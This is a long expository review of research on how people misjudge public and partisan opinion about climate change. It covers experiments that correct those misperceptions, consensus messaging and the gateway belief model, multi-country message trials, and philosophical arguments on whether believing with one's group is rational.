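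Dixon, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The complexity of pluralistic ignorance in Republican climate change policy support*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Republican voters about climate policies and came to a different conclusion. Republicans who supported the policies recognised that most of their party did too. The mistake lay mainly with the opponents, who tended to think that other Republicans agreed with them. If so, what looks like pluralistic ignorance among Republicans is really a minority that thinks it is the majority. (Dixon and colleagues published a correction to the paper in January 2025.)

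The two results are hard to reconcile. Three-quarters of Pompeo and Serdarevic's participants believed that climate change is happening. If all of them had guessed the correct 76, the remaining quarter would have needed to guess −12 on average for the overall average to be 54. Many believers must therefore have underestimated the figure for their own party. One survey asked about a fact and the other about policies, and Republicans may know more about their party's view of one than of the other. Only Dixon and colleagues had a representative sample, which is a reason to give their result more weight.

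### Drift towards the middle

Tiede, Maur and Betsch, in *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance*, argue from five experiments with 5,081 people that people can also misjudge what others think because of the ordinary way they estimate proportions, which has nothing to do with groups. Someone unsure of a percentage tends to guess nearer the middle than the truth, which is a sensible way to hedge. If nearly everyone a woman knows supports wind power, but she suspects her friends aren't typical, she would do well to guess a lower figure for the whole country.

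In a simple version of this idea, people halve the distance between the true figure and 50:

guess = 50 + (true figure − 50)/2

If people's guesses average halfway between the true figure and 50%, they will put support for a policy at 60% when it is really 70%, and at 35% when it is really 20%. This makes them underestimate large groups and overestimate small ones, even without any bias for or against climate action.

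Tiede and colleagues found overestimates of this kind when they asked about rare behaviour. In an experiment described in *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026), the team asked people whether they would donate 1% of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, then gave them the chance to do it. About 37% said they were willing, and 4% donated. On average, participants guessed that 23% of the others had donated.

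Several other teams have collected guesses about the public's climate views. In *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*, Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024) asked Americans how many other Americans think people should try to fight global warming. In *Pluralistic ignorance and climate policies*, Galdikiene, Jaraite and Kajackaite asked Democrats and Republicans about support for a carbon tax. In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) asked people in 11 countries how many of their fellow citizens hold humans at least partly responsible for climate change. In *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs*, Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues asked Germans about climate change and several policies. The table compares some of these guesses with the halving rule.

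| Study | Group that people guessed about | True share | Typical guess | Guess under the halving rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparkman and colleagues | Americans worried about climate change | 66% | 43% | 58% |
| Sparkman and colleagues | Americans who support a carbon tax | 67% | 37% | 58.5% |
| Sparkman and colleagues | Americans who support renewable energy on public land | 80% | 43% | 65% |
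| Galdikiene and colleagues | American voters who support a carbon tax | 66% | 61% | 58% |
| Andre and colleagues | Americans who think people should fight warming | 79% | 61% | 64.5% |
| Pompeo and Serdarevic | Republicans who think climate change is happening | 76% | 54% | 63% |
| Geiger and colleagues | Brazilians who hold humans at least partly responsible | 88% | 67% | 69% |
| Barnfield and colleagues | Germans who would ban new petrol and diesel cars | 28% | 33% | 39% |
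| Tiede and colleagues | Participants who donated 1% of their income | 4% | 23% | 27% |

Four of the nine guesses are within 4 points of the rule's prediction, which is good for such a crude formula. The rule fails badly on Sparkman and colleagues' survey, where the guesses are 15 to 22 points lower than it predicts. Hedging towards 50 can't move a guess past 50, so something else must have pushed these guesses down. Sceptics may get more attention than their numbers justify, and people may also hedge towards a figure lower than 50. Tiede and colleagues' participants guessed that about 34% of others were willing to donate, which is slightly further from 50 than the true figure of 37%.

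A result from China is also hard to explain by hedging alone. There, 23% of people say humans are mainly responsible for climate change, and 64% say humans are partly responsible. People overestimated the first group by 17 points and underestimated the second by 29, so they thought the first group was larger. Hedging alone would shrink the estimated gap between the groups, but it wouldn't reverse it. It also wouldn't explain why, in Dixon and colleagues' survey, Republicans who opposed climate policy misjudged their party while Republicans who supported it mostly didn't.

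The two American surveys in the table about a carbon tax described nearly the same policy, but the average guess was 37% in one and 61% in the other. Galdikiene and colleagues asked online volunteers about registered voters, and offered 50 cents to the 5% who guessed most accurately. Their participants had also just answered several questions about climate change. These details don't obviously explain the 24-point gap, so neither figure is a safe estimate of what Americans think about each other.

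The true figure also depends on what is being measured. About 65% of Barnfield and colleagues' German participants agreed that human activity is the primary cause of global warming, and the typical guess at that share was about 3 points higher. But in an earlier poll, 90% of Germans said that humans contribute to warming. A German who guesses 68% is close to the first figure but 22 points below the second. Likewise, an American who says that only 40% of the country supports climate action may be thinking of the share who do anything about climate change.

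### How a correction could work

Barnfield and colleagues, drawing on a 2016 review by the psychologists Miller and Prentice, describe three ways in which learning about public opinion could affect a person. One is that it can make people more willing to say what they already believe. Someone who accepts climate change may keep quiet because she thinks she is in the minority, then speak up when she learns otherwise. Geiger and Swim found in 2016 that American psychology students were more willing to discuss climate change with their peers when they believed those peers shared their views.

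Learning about public opinion could also make action seem worthwhile. Giving up flying achieves almost nothing unless millions of people do it, so it makes sense to consider how many others would join in. In 2014, Bolsen and colleagues falsely told some Americans that only a small minority of the public blamed humans for climate change and would consider steps like driving a smaller car. These participants became less willing to act. Telling people that a majority would take such steps mostly had no effect.

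Other people's agreement can also be evidence. If most voters accept that humans are warming the planet, perhaps they have heard good arguments for it. But most voters haven't studied the climate, and many of them rely on the same few sources, so their agreement is weak evidence. Suppose a man thinks there is a 40% chance that humans are the main cause, and that a large majority of the public would be 1.2 times as likely to believe this if it were true as if it were false. Learning that a large majority does believe it raises his odds from 0.67 to 0.8, which brings his estimate to 44%. An experiment would need a lot of participants to detect a change that small.

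Of these routes, only the last changes anyone's view of the facts. Identity protection would be another way to change it, because accepting a claim is no longer risky once a person learns that her group accepts it. She would then have reason to respond more to a figure about her own party than to one about the whole country. But she might also do so because she trusts the judgment of her party's members, as with party cues, so a stronger response to the party figure would not by itself be evidence of identity protection.

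### What researchers told people

In *Communicating Republicans' Level of Support for Climate Policy Briefly Increases Personal Support* (2024), Lyons and Hasell compared the effects of telling people how many Democrats, Republicans or Americans overall support climate policy, and surveyed the same people again later. Most other experiments of this kind have used a figure for the whole country.

| Study | Participants | What some of them learned |
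|---|---|---|
| Andre and colleagues | 6,000 Americans | 62% of Americans try to fight global warming, or 79% think people should |
| Lyons and Hasell | About 1,600 Americans | How many Democrats, Republicans or Americans support climate and energy policies |
| Pompeo and Serdarevic | 2,319 Republicans | How many Republicans, or how many Americans, say climate change is happening |
| Geiger and colleagues | 3,653 people in 11 countries | 71% to 88% of their country, depending on the country, hold humans at least partly responsible |
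| Barnfield and colleagues | 2,801 Germans | 90% of Germans say humans contribute to warming, and large majorities back several policies |
| Tiede and colleagues | Participants in two surveys | 68% were willing to donate 1% of their income, or 4% did |
| Galdikiene and colleagues | 1,587 American Democrats and Republicans | 66% of voters support a carbon tax |

In each experiment, the researchers randomly chose who would see the figures and compared those people with others who didn't.

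### Effects on second-order beliefs

People usually accept the figures. In Galdikiene and colleagues' experiment, participants who had first guessed too low gave final estimates 9 points higher than similar people who saw no figure, and those who had guessed too high gave final estimates 10 points lower. In a small follow-up in Brazil by Geiger and colleagues, people who had seen the real number gave estimates of how many Brazilians hold humans responsible that were 11 points higher than those of people who had not.

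Some of the change lasts. Barnfield and colleagues showed Germans a page of poll results shortly before the 2021 federal election and questioned them again about two weeks later. Participants who had seen the page still estimated public support for climate policies 2 to 3 points higher, on average, than those who hadn't. The effect came mostly from people who started with low estimates. Among the third of participants with the lowest estimates of support for a carbon tax, the difference was 8 points.

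Pompeo and Serdarevic asked their Republican participants what the Republican Party's position on climate change was. About 45% of those given no figures thought the party's position was that climate change is happening, compared with 68% of those told what other Republicans believed and 55% of those told what Americans believed. The larger effect of the figure about Republicans shows that participants took the information in.

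### Effects on people's own beliefs and policy support

Kahan's theory is about factual beliefs, but few of these researchers measured whether such beliefs changed. Barnfield and colleagues did, after showing people that 90% of Germans think humans contribute to global warming. Immediately afterward, these people agreed no more than others that human activity is the primary cause of global warming. The estimated difference was 0.02 points on the agreement scale (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). There was also no clear effect among people with low estimates of public agreement, even though the 90% figure differed most from their estimates.

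Sabherwal and colleagues (2021) got a more encouraging result when they told Americans that most of their compatriots were angry about the lack of action on climate change. According to Geiger and colleagues, this raised belief in climate change as well as policy support. However, the figure did not come from a real poll. Researchers can make an invented majority as large and surprising as they like, which campaigners can't honestly do.

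The evidence on policy support is more plentiful and more mixed. Barnfield and colleagues describe an experiment by Mildenberger and Tingley (2019), in which Americans became more supportive of a climate agreement between the United States and China after learning that 98% of Chinese people believe global warming is happening. The agreement probably seemed more worthwhile to them, because a country whose people accept that warming is happening is more likely to keep its side of the deal. A desire to fit in probably had little to do with it, since few Americans worry about their standing among the Chinese.

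Lyons and Hasell's experiment is closer to Kahan's theory. According to SciCommBites' *Americans Want Climate Policy*, they showed people a graphic reporting, for example, that 57% of Republicans supported regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant. Republicans who saw it increased their own support for climate policies by about 5% on average. But they gave climate policy no higher priority among six national issues, and the increase in support had largely disappeared a week later.

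Republicans did seem to keep part of their corrected view of the party for that week. If their support had depended on what they thought other Republicans believed, some of the increase in support should have lasted too. Some may have lasted, but too little to measure. Reading a page of favourable numbers may instead have put people in a favourable mood that wore off.

Andre and colleagues found that telling people either of their figures about Americans raised support for climate policies, and more so among people who doubted climate change. Geiger and colleagues found no effect on the priority people thought their government should give climate change, and Galdikiene and colleagues found none on policy support. Drews and colleagues reported in 2022 that telling people in Spain about support for a carbon tax had little effect on their acceptance of one.

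Seeing the poll results didn't change Germans' policy views, but at first it led them to rate three of four climate laws as slightly more likely to pass, by 0.09 to 0.15 points on a five-point scale. Two weeks later, after the election, the difference was gone. People could learn much more about what the next parliament would do from the election result than from an opinion poll.

### Effects on donations and other behaviour

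Andre and colleagues got the best result for this approach. They had each participant divide $450 between themselves and a charity that offsets carbon emissions, and carried out the choices of a few participants picked at random. People who learned that 62% of Americans try to fight global warming gave $12 (4.7%) more than the comparison group. Those who learned that 79% think people should try gave $16 (6.3%) more. Participants had first guessed the figure for a chance to earn a dollar, and then saw the real one as feedback, which made the purpose of the study less obvious.

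Climate sceptics responded most to learning how many Americans try to fight global warming. People who accept human-caused climate change gave $142 more than people who don't, and this information reduced the gap by 27%. It described the whole country, Democrats included, so Republican sceptics who cared only about their party should not have responded much. Andre and colleagues tentatively suggest that sceptics tend to put more weight on loyalty to their community, and that "most Americans" may count as that community.

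Pompeo and Serdarevic also offered to donate a dollar on each participant's behalf, at no cost to the participant, to ConservAmerica, an environmental group formerly known as Republicans for Environmental Protection. Among people who got no information, 62% accepted, compared with 58% of those who got it, a small drop that could be due to chance. It made no difference whether the figure was about Republicans or Americans.

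These participants had just learned that their party was more accepting of climate change than they had thought, but this didn't make them more likely to authorise a free donation. This is some evidence against the idea that fear of their party stops Republicans from supporting climate causes. But the donations were private, so participants had little to fear. Only about 12% of those who donated were willing to announce it on social media, which is too few to say much about what people would do in public.

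According to Milligan's account of a study by Tiede and colleagues, people who learned that 68% of participants were willing to donate became more willing to donate themselves, but actual donations did not clearly change. People who learned that only 4% had donated were no more willing to discuss climate change, sign petitions or donate than people who saw no figure. The University of Erfurt reports Tiede's conclusion that the main challenge may be to make climate-friendly behaviour easier, rather than to convince more people to support it.

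Galdikiene and colleagues found that correcting people's beliefs about public support for a policy can reduce how much they give to promote it. Their participants divided $10 between themselves and a group that lobbies for climate policies, including a carbon tax. On average, people who were told that 66% of voters support such a tax gave $1.97, compared with $2.19 for those who weren't told, a difference that could be due to chance. But learning the figure reduced donations among people who had overestimated support, and did not raise them among people who had underestimated it.

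They also tested public behaviour by asking how much participants would want for attending a five-minute video call about climate policy with someone from their own party, who would know what they had donated. People who had seen the figure asked for less. This fits the idea that learning about a majority frees people to speak, although the call remained hypothetical for nearly everyone. (The researchers did arrange one, and neither person turned up.)

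Geiger and colleagues also found weak evidence, across 11 countries, that people who accept climate change become more willing to express their opinion to strangers after learning how many others accept it. The effect was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 90% credible interval from −0.02 to 0.11. At that size, a random person who had learned this would be more willing than one who hadn't about 51% of the time. Learning it had no effect on willingness to change one's lifestyle.

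### Why the results differ

The effect of telling people what others think depends partly on how far off their guesses were. Andre and colleagues' participants underestimated the share of Americans who think people should fight warming by 17 percentage points, while Galdikiene and colleagues' participants underestimated support for a carbon tax by only 5. In the second study, 39% of participants had guessed too high, so learning the actual figure moved many people in each direction and the average barely changed.

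A rough calculation shows how weak a small correction may be. In Andre and colleagues' first survey, people gave about $6.50 more for each 10 points by which their estimate of how many Americans think people should fight warming was higher. If that relationship is causal, correcting a 17-point error would raise donations by about $11, which is not far from the $16 they found. Raising estimates by 3 points, as the German poll results did, would be worth only about $2. (The German estimates may have risen more at first, since Barnfield and colleagues didn't measure them again until two weeks later.)

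There must also be people left to persuade. Most Germans already accept that humans are warming the planet, so even a convincing poll could convert few people there. Geiger and colleagues tested their message only on people who accepted climate change, so their results don't show whether it could persuade anyone else. Sceptics responded most in Andre and colleagues' sample, and an experiment with few sceptics would not detect that.

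Why overestimators sometimes give less is harder to explain. Galdikiene and colleagues suggest that people dislike paying more than others do, and that learning support is lower than they thought gives them an excuse to keep their money. Yet Andre and colleagues' overestimators gave slightly more after seeing the figure, if anything. In Germany, people who initially gave high estimates of public support became slightly less supportive of three climate policies, by about 0.13 to 0.16 points, while those who gave low estimates became slightly more supportive. But two weeks later, the information hadn't noticeably lowered the high group's estimates, so the idea that people simply adjust their support to match the majority's doesn't quite fit.

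In Tiede and colleagues' work on rare behaviour, most people support climate action but few donate to it, and people overestimate how many do. If people do sometimes give less when they learn that fewer others agree, a campaigner who corrects this mistake could reduce donations.

The group that the figure describes also matters, but the evidence on this is thin. Lyons and Hasell found that Republicans' support rose after they saw the Republican figure, as Kahan would expect. Democrats' support rose most after they saw the figure for all Americans, perhaps because they already knew that Democrats support climate policy. A Republican majority in favour of regulating carbon dioxide is also more surprising than a national one. People may have responded to the surprise, to their shared identity or to both, as with the Republican politicians who corrected a Republican senator.

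Campaigners can also cite a party majority only where one exists. Most Republicans may accept that the climate is changing and support some policies to deal with it, but only 21% told Pew in 2026 that humans are the main cause. The parties are far more divided on the cause than on whether the climate is changing, and an honest message about what most Republicans think the cause is would give a Republican who accepts the science a reason to keep quiet.

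## Messages about scientific agreement, and trials that compare many messages

Campaigners can tell a Republican that at least 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. This is much better evidence than a poll showing where her party stands, because climate scientists have studied the question, while most of the Republicans polled know no more about it than she does. But her friends aren't climate scientists, so the message doesn't make the belief any safer to hold among them.

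How strongly scientific agreement counts as evidence for a person depends on how much they trust scientists. Suppose a man thinks there is a 40% chance that humans are the main cause of warming. If he thinks such wide agreement among scientists is ten times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, his odds rise from 0.67 to 6.7, which is a probability of 87%. If he suspects that climate scientists say whatever gets their research funded, he might think the agreement is only 1.2 times as likely when the claim is true, which would raise his probability to 44%.

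He could also decide that many of the scientists aren't real experts, as participants did in the experiment by Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman. But a 97% majority is hard to dismiss this way. Even if he rejected nine in ten of the scientists who agree and none of those who don't, about ten would still agree for every three who don't.

### The gateway belief model

People tend to underestimate how much scientists agree. According to the "gateway belief" model, correcting this second-order belief leads to a series of smaller changes. A person who raises her estimate of scientific agreement becomes more confident that the climate is changing and that humans are the cause, and she worries more. These changes then make her more supportive of public action. Because a message about scientific agreement proposes no policy, the model predicts that it will affect policy support mainly through these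 changes in belief and worry.

The model comes from *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015), an experiment with 1,104 Americans. Participants estimated the percentage of climate scientists who agree and gave their own views, then did both again at the end of the survey. In between, most saw the 97% figure as a sentence, a pie chart or a metaphor, while a comparison group did not. The table shows the average answers on scales from 0 to 100. The last column comes from multiplying the model's estimates for each step.

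| Outcome | Before | After | Change due to the message, according to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated agreement among scientists | 67.0 | 79.7 | 12.8 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 73.1 | 77.0 | 1.5 |
| Belief that humans are causing it | 64.0 | 68.0 | 1.9 |
| Worry | 62.8 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| Support for public action | 75.2 | 76.9 | 0.5 |

For example, each extra point of estimated agreement raised belief in a human cause by 0.15 points, and 12.8 × 0.15 ≈ 1.9. Support for action depends on all three of the beliefs and feelings in the middle rows:

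0.08 × 1.5 + 0.08 × 1.9 + 0.19 × 1.3 ≈ 0.5

The changes in the last column are less than half as large as the before-and-after changes in people's own views. Some of this gap may come from people answering the same questions twice, or the model may not capture all of the message's effect.

The later steps are also less certain than the first, because the researchers chose at random who saw the message but not whose estimate of agreement went up. A participant who wanted to please the researchers might have raised all her answers, and the data would look as if one belief had changed the next.

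The same team ran a larger test with 6,301 Americans, half of whom saw the message (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, 2019, *The gateway belief model*). They disguised the test's purpose with questions about the Apple Watch, drunk-driving laws and a Star Wars film. The results again fitted the model, and this time the message also raised support for action directly. Conservatives and people who doubted climate change were more likely than others to move towards the scientists' view.

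This last result seems to count against Kahan's theory, which van der Linden and his co-authors say predicts that hearing about the consensus will push the two sides further apart. Most of the other experiments they review didn't find that the sides moved apart either. A replication in China, *The Gateway Belief Model* (2025), found that people who felt less affected by global warming changed their estimates of the consensus more.

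### The test in 27 countries

Nearly all the early experiments took place in rich, English-speaking countries. Većkalov and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, recruited 10,527 people online across six continents. Before seeing any message, participants estimated scientific agreement at 85% on average, so they had less room to raise their estimates than the Americans in the earlier experiments.

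The table shows the effect of the 97% message in standard deviations. The last column gives the chance that a random person who saw the message would score higher than a random person who didn't. A value of 50% means no effect.

| Outcome | Effect | 95% confidence interval | Chance of a higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated agreement among scientists | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 | 63% |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 | 52% |
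| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 | 53% |
| Worry | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 | 51% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 | 51% |

The effects get smaller towards the end of the chain, as the gateway model predicts, and may disappear by the last step. A second message, which added that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis, was no more effective.

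Većkalov and colleagues cite two earlier meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many experiments) that found figures similar to these. Consensus messages moved people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.56 standard deviations and their own climate attitudes by 0.09 to 0.12. One of the meta-analyses also covered other kinds of climate message and found that they had no effect on support for public action.

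People on the right and people with little trust in climate scientists corrected their estimates of scientific agreement more than others, mainly because they had started with lower ones. But among people who started with the same estimate, those on the left tended to change it more than those on the right. Identity protection could explain this difference, but so could the right's lower trust in scientists. The estimates also measure what people think scientists believe, which a sceptic can revise without changing their own view.

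Trust is also hard to change. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists*, a plan for a forthcoming trial, cites a 2025 experiment by Gligorić, Van Kleef and Rutjens in which messages tailored to American conservatives did not change their trust in scientists.

### Kahan's objection

Campaigners had been publicising the scientific consensus for years before these experiments. Kahan argued that the approach could not be working very well, because public understanding of the consensus had hardly changed in that time. The partisan gap over the cause of warming had not closed either, and in Gallup's polls it has grown since 2001.

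Van der Linden and his colleagues reply that the campaigns reached too few people. In 2014, only 12% of Americans knew that at least 90% of climate scientists agreed. Meanwhile, organised opponents of climate policy were telling the public that scientists disagreed. The political strategist Frank Luntz had recommended this approach in 2002, arguing that people's views would change if they came to think the science was settled.

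Kahan's argument is incomplete because nobody knows what Americans would have believed without the campaigns. Opposing messages may have cancelled out real progress. But this objection also supports much of his case, because if opponents can cancel out the message, its effect in a survey, where nobody disputes it, is weak evidence of what a campaign would achieve. *The gateway belief model* cites experiments in which the message persuaded fewer people when someone disputed it.

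Kahan also questioned whether the original experiment had significantly changed people's own beliefs or their support for action. In *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach answer that the experiment did change key beliefs, and that they had predicted only an indirect effect on support. The later experiments mostly support their claim about beliefs. Kahan's doubts about the message's practical importance look stronger, since half a point of extra support on a 100-point scale would be very hard to notice in an election.

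### Eleven messages in 63 countries

A consensus message might look better than a patriotic one only because different researchers tested them on different people with different questions. To compare messages fairly, researchers can test them all in one experiment, sometimes called a megastudy or an intervention tournament.

The largest of these on climate change is by Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. They invited behavioural scientists to propose messages and exercises, and chose 11 from 36 proposals. They then randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of the 11 or to a comparison group, which read a passage from *Great Expectations*. Everyone then faced the same four measures:

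- belief in climate change, from 0 to 100
- support for nine climate policies, from 0 to 100
- willingness to share a fact about diet and carbon emissions on social media
- up to eight pages of a tedious number-checking task, with a real tree planted for each page completed

The message that raised belief the most, by 2.3 points (94% credible interval 1.6 to 2.9), made climate change feel closer in place and time. Writing a letter to a child who would read it in the future raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points. Gloomy messages about the consequences of climate change increased willingness to share by 12.1 points. No message increased tree planting, and about half reduced it.

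Three of the messages were the most relevant to group identity. One appealed to the moral values of loyalty, authority and purity, a "system justification" message presented protecting the environment as a way of protecting the nation's way of life, and the third reported the scientific consensus. None of them had the largest effect on any measure, so their average effects were no larger than 2.3 points on belief and 2.6 on policy support.

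Messages about norms did no better. One that corrected people's mistakes about what others think had no effect on belief, policy support or sharing, and it reduced tree planting. An appeal to join in and work together also reduced tree planting, and it lowered willingness to share by up to 12 points among people who firmly rejected climate change. A third message, about growing numbers of people taking action, was not among the best on any measure.

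The messages that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest, so people may have run out of patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each message took, the moral-values, system-justification and consensus messages all seemed to increase tree planting, as did two of the norm messages. But this analysis was exploratory, and messages in a real campaign would also take up people's time. Improvement was also hard to detect, because 53% of the comparison group had already completed all eight pages.

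Average belief in climate change was already about 86 out of 100, so most participants needed little persuading. Several messages, including the one that made climate change feel closer, still raised belief among people who started below 35. Almost none raised sceptics' support for climate policy, and the gloomy messages lowered it. Sceptics can apparently become a little more convinced of the problem without wanting the usual remedies, as solution aversion would suggest.

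Some effects look much larger in smaller groups. For example, one exercise raised policy support by 18% among highly educated American conservatives. But with 11 messages and dozens of possible groups, a few large results will appear by chance, and Vlasceanu and colleagues recommend testing such results again before relying on them.

### Later trials

The scientific consensus message did better in a trial of the ten most-cited climate messages in the United States. *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026) reports that it did the most to convince people that the world has warmed over the past century, though only by a few percentage points. Several messages changed attitudes among both Democrats and Republicans, but none made people more likely to say they would donate to an environmental organisation.

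The consensus message may have come top here but not in the 63-country trial partly because the questions differed. Whether the world has warmed is close to what the message is about, whereas the belief questions in the larger trial included whether climate change is a serious threat to humanity. Under the gateway model, we would expect the message to have a smaller effect on beliefs about that threat.

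In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) tested 17 messages on 31,324 Americans. They measured advocacy, such as joining a climate group or writing a letter to a member of Congress, and they delivered the letters. The most consistently effective message combined examples of successful campaigns with the claim that taking part makes people happier. It raised advocacy by up to 10 percentage points and was also the best message among Democrats.

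An appeal to purity was also among the most effective messages, and it worked even among Republicans. It described America's natural monuments as sacred and asked participants to write about whether the country should keep its natural world pure. This result is more encouraging for moral reframing than the failed replications, in which participants mostly just read a short text. But people can want to keep national parks unspoiled whatever they think is warming the planet, so the result is weak evidence about factual belief.

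Other trials have identified methods that don't work. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* reports that telling people the size of their carbon footprint did not change their behaviour, although environmental agencies widely promote this technique.

### The effects next to the partisan gap

In Pew's 2026 survey, 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans said that humans are the main cause of warming, a gap of 54 points. The experiments measure how strongly people believe something, so their results need converting before they can be compared with this gap in percentages.

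We can roughly convert the gap between the parties into standard deviations by assuming that strength of belief follows a bell curve with the same spread in both parties, and that people blame humans when their belief passes a certain threshold. The average Democrat and the average Republican are then about 1.5 standard deviations apart. Across the 27 countries, the consensus message moved belief in a human cause by 0.10 standard deviations. If every Republican moved by that much, the share of Republicans who blame humans would rise from 21% to 24%. If Democrats heard the message too, their share would rise from 75% to 78%, and the gap would still be 54 points.

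The effect could be larger in the United States, where Vlasceanu and colleagues found that the best messages worked much better than they did worldwide. An effect twice as large would bring the Republican share to 27%. But *Communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* reports that 40% of the effect remained after 26 days in a study that surveyed Americans twice, and that it lasted best among people who doubted or dismissed climate change. If 40% of the smaller effect remained, the Republican share after a month would be about 22%, one point higher than before the message.

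## Whether believing with one's group is irrational

In *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi distinguishes two ways of judging a belief. Practical rationality is about whether the belief serves the person who holds it, and epistemic rationality is about whether it fits the evidence. His example is a father who thinks his two-year-old is the cutest child in the world, which may make it easier for him to get up for her at four in the morning. The belief is useful to him, but that makes it no more likely to be true, and he knows that many other parents think the same about their own children.

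Kahan's argument that citizens do well to agree with their friends about the climate concerns only practical rationality. If he is right, a person benefits from sharing her friends' belief, but their approval gives her no reason to think it true, since they would approve just as much if it were false. Carter and McKenna, in *Skepticism Motivated*, likewise accept that it may be prudent to defer to people because they share one's values, but deny that shared values are a good reason to trust them on a factual matter like global warming.

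Believing with one's group could still be epistemically rational if the group's opinion is good evidence. Philosophers disagree about how often it is.

### Following a bad map

Levy (2022) argues in *Bad Beliefs* that people who reject climate science or vaccines mostly reason as well as those who accept them, but that they trust unreliable sources. He compares them to a tourist who reads a map correctly but gets lost because pranksters have altered it.

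Levy's case depends on what philosophers call higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable the direct evidence is or how other people have responded to it. In one experiment, 54% of lung specialists ordered a CT scan for a patient described to them. Among other specialists, who were told that a colleague had already ordered the scan, 71% let it go ahead. The researchers called this a bias because both groups were told of the same symptoms. Levy replies that on a close question, another doctor's decision is a good reason to lean towards the scan.

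According to *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information on the Beliefs* (2024), people can trust members of their own party even if they have no wish to fit in, because they infer that those members are more likely to be right.

In *The Truth About Denial*, Bardon (2020) gives motives a much larger role. Bardon says that someone is in denial when she has little reason to believe a claim, has encountered good reasons to doubt it, and believes it only because of an emotional need. The last condition is the hardest to check. Levy and Bardon could disagree about whether a particular climate sceptic would keep the belief without the emotional need, and experiments on motive haven't settled how often people would.

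Levy's tourist is blameless only if nothing suggests that the map is wrong. A tourist who sees half the crowd walking the other way with a different map has some reason to check. Most partisans do too, because they know that the other party disagrees with them.

Trusting one's own side is also unreliable across several topics. Carter and McKenna cite a survey in which 68% of people on the left and 12% on the right thought most scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Only 20% on the left and 37% on the right thought most scientists agree that nuclear waste can safely be stored underground. Reports from the US National Academy of Sciences describe a consensus on both points. A person on either side who adopted the usual view among her peers would have been wrong about what scientists think at least once. Levy could answer that she was reasonable but unlucky in her sources,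 though this answer is weaker once she has seen the reports.

### When agreement is evidence

How much a group's agreement is worth depends on how its members reached it. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that a new gun law reduces crime, and ten friends all tell her that it does. Each friend gets questions like this right 60% of the time. If they judged independently, so that one friend's mistake makes another's no more likely, each opinion has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. She can multiply the ten ratios:

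1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58

Odds of 58 to 1 equal a probability of about 98%. But if all ten friends got their opinion from the same commentator, who is also right 60% of the time, she has heard one opinion ten times. The ratio is then 1.5, so her estimate should rise only to 60%.

| How the ten friends reached their opinion | Likelihood ratio | Her new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, each right 60% of the time | 58 | 98% |
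| By copying three independent commentators, each right 60% of the time | 3.4 | 77% |
| By copying one commentator, right 60% of the time | 1.5 | 60% |
| Independently, each right 50% of the time | 1 | 50% |
| Independently, each right 40% of the time | 0.017 | 2% |

Real friends usually fall between the first row and the third, because they read some of the same news and talk to each other. Copying isn't always a bad way to form an opinion. If the commentator were right 90% of the time, the woman should be 90% confident on the strength of that record. The number of friends who were listening would add little unless each had checked the record for themselves.

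The last row is the most troubling, because people can't easily tell when it applies to them. In *Zetetic Intransigence and Democratic Participation*, Joshi imagines two medieval doctors looking for a cure for the plague. Both do worse than chance, yet each may have good grounds for thinking that the other does better.

### Agreeing with a party about everything

Kahan pointed out that unrelated beliefs about guns and the climate cluster together, and the same is true of beliefs on many other questions. Joshi describes a survey of 406 people whose opinions on nine political issues, most of them about policy or morals, varied largely along a single left–right line. For example, the correlation between seeing illegal immigration as a serious problem and supporting gun control was −0.385, nearly as strong as the correlation between height and weight among male students.

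Joshi thinks the clustering of political opinions should worry anyone who agrees with one party on every disputed question. If members of the public took a hard physics test, the physicists' answers would cluster around the truth and everyone else's would be scattered. Political opinions instead form two clusters. If one party were right on every disputed question, the other would be wrong on all of them, which is much worse than it would do by guessing. Ignorance or low intelligence would produce scattered mistakes, so something else would have to explain such consistent error.

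A general distrust of experts might explain the pattern, and liberals could point to conservative doubts about climate science. But Joshi notes that conservatives are often closer than liberals to economists' views, and that more liberals than conservatives consider astrology scientific. Joshi allows that some other difference between the two sides might explain the pattern, and leaves it to partisans to find one.

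In *The Rational Partisan*, Hedden replies that a second cluster needs no such explanation, because its members may just be copying a leader. If 100,000 people independently answer ten yes-or-no questions, each with a 60% chance of being right on each question, about 605 of them (0.6¹⁰ of the total) will get all ten right. About 403 will share any particular set of answers with one mistake, so the most popular set is the correct one. If more people then join and copy all their answers from a leader chosen at random, they form a second cluster. Someone who finds herself at the centre of one of the two clusters has about a 50% chance of being right about everything, compared with 0.6% for an independent person picked at random.

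Hedden and Joshi nearly agree about any single disputed question, though their overall conclusions sound opposed. Hedden concludes that belonging to a cluster should make people more confident that they are right about everything. But in Hedden's model, a person who knows only that the two clusters disagree about a question should become less confident in her answer, dropping from 60% to about 50%. The cluster around the truth in this example also contains only 0.6% of the independent people. Hedden accepts that this cluster need not be either major party, and blocs as large as those parties probably result largely from people copying each other or sharing sources of news.

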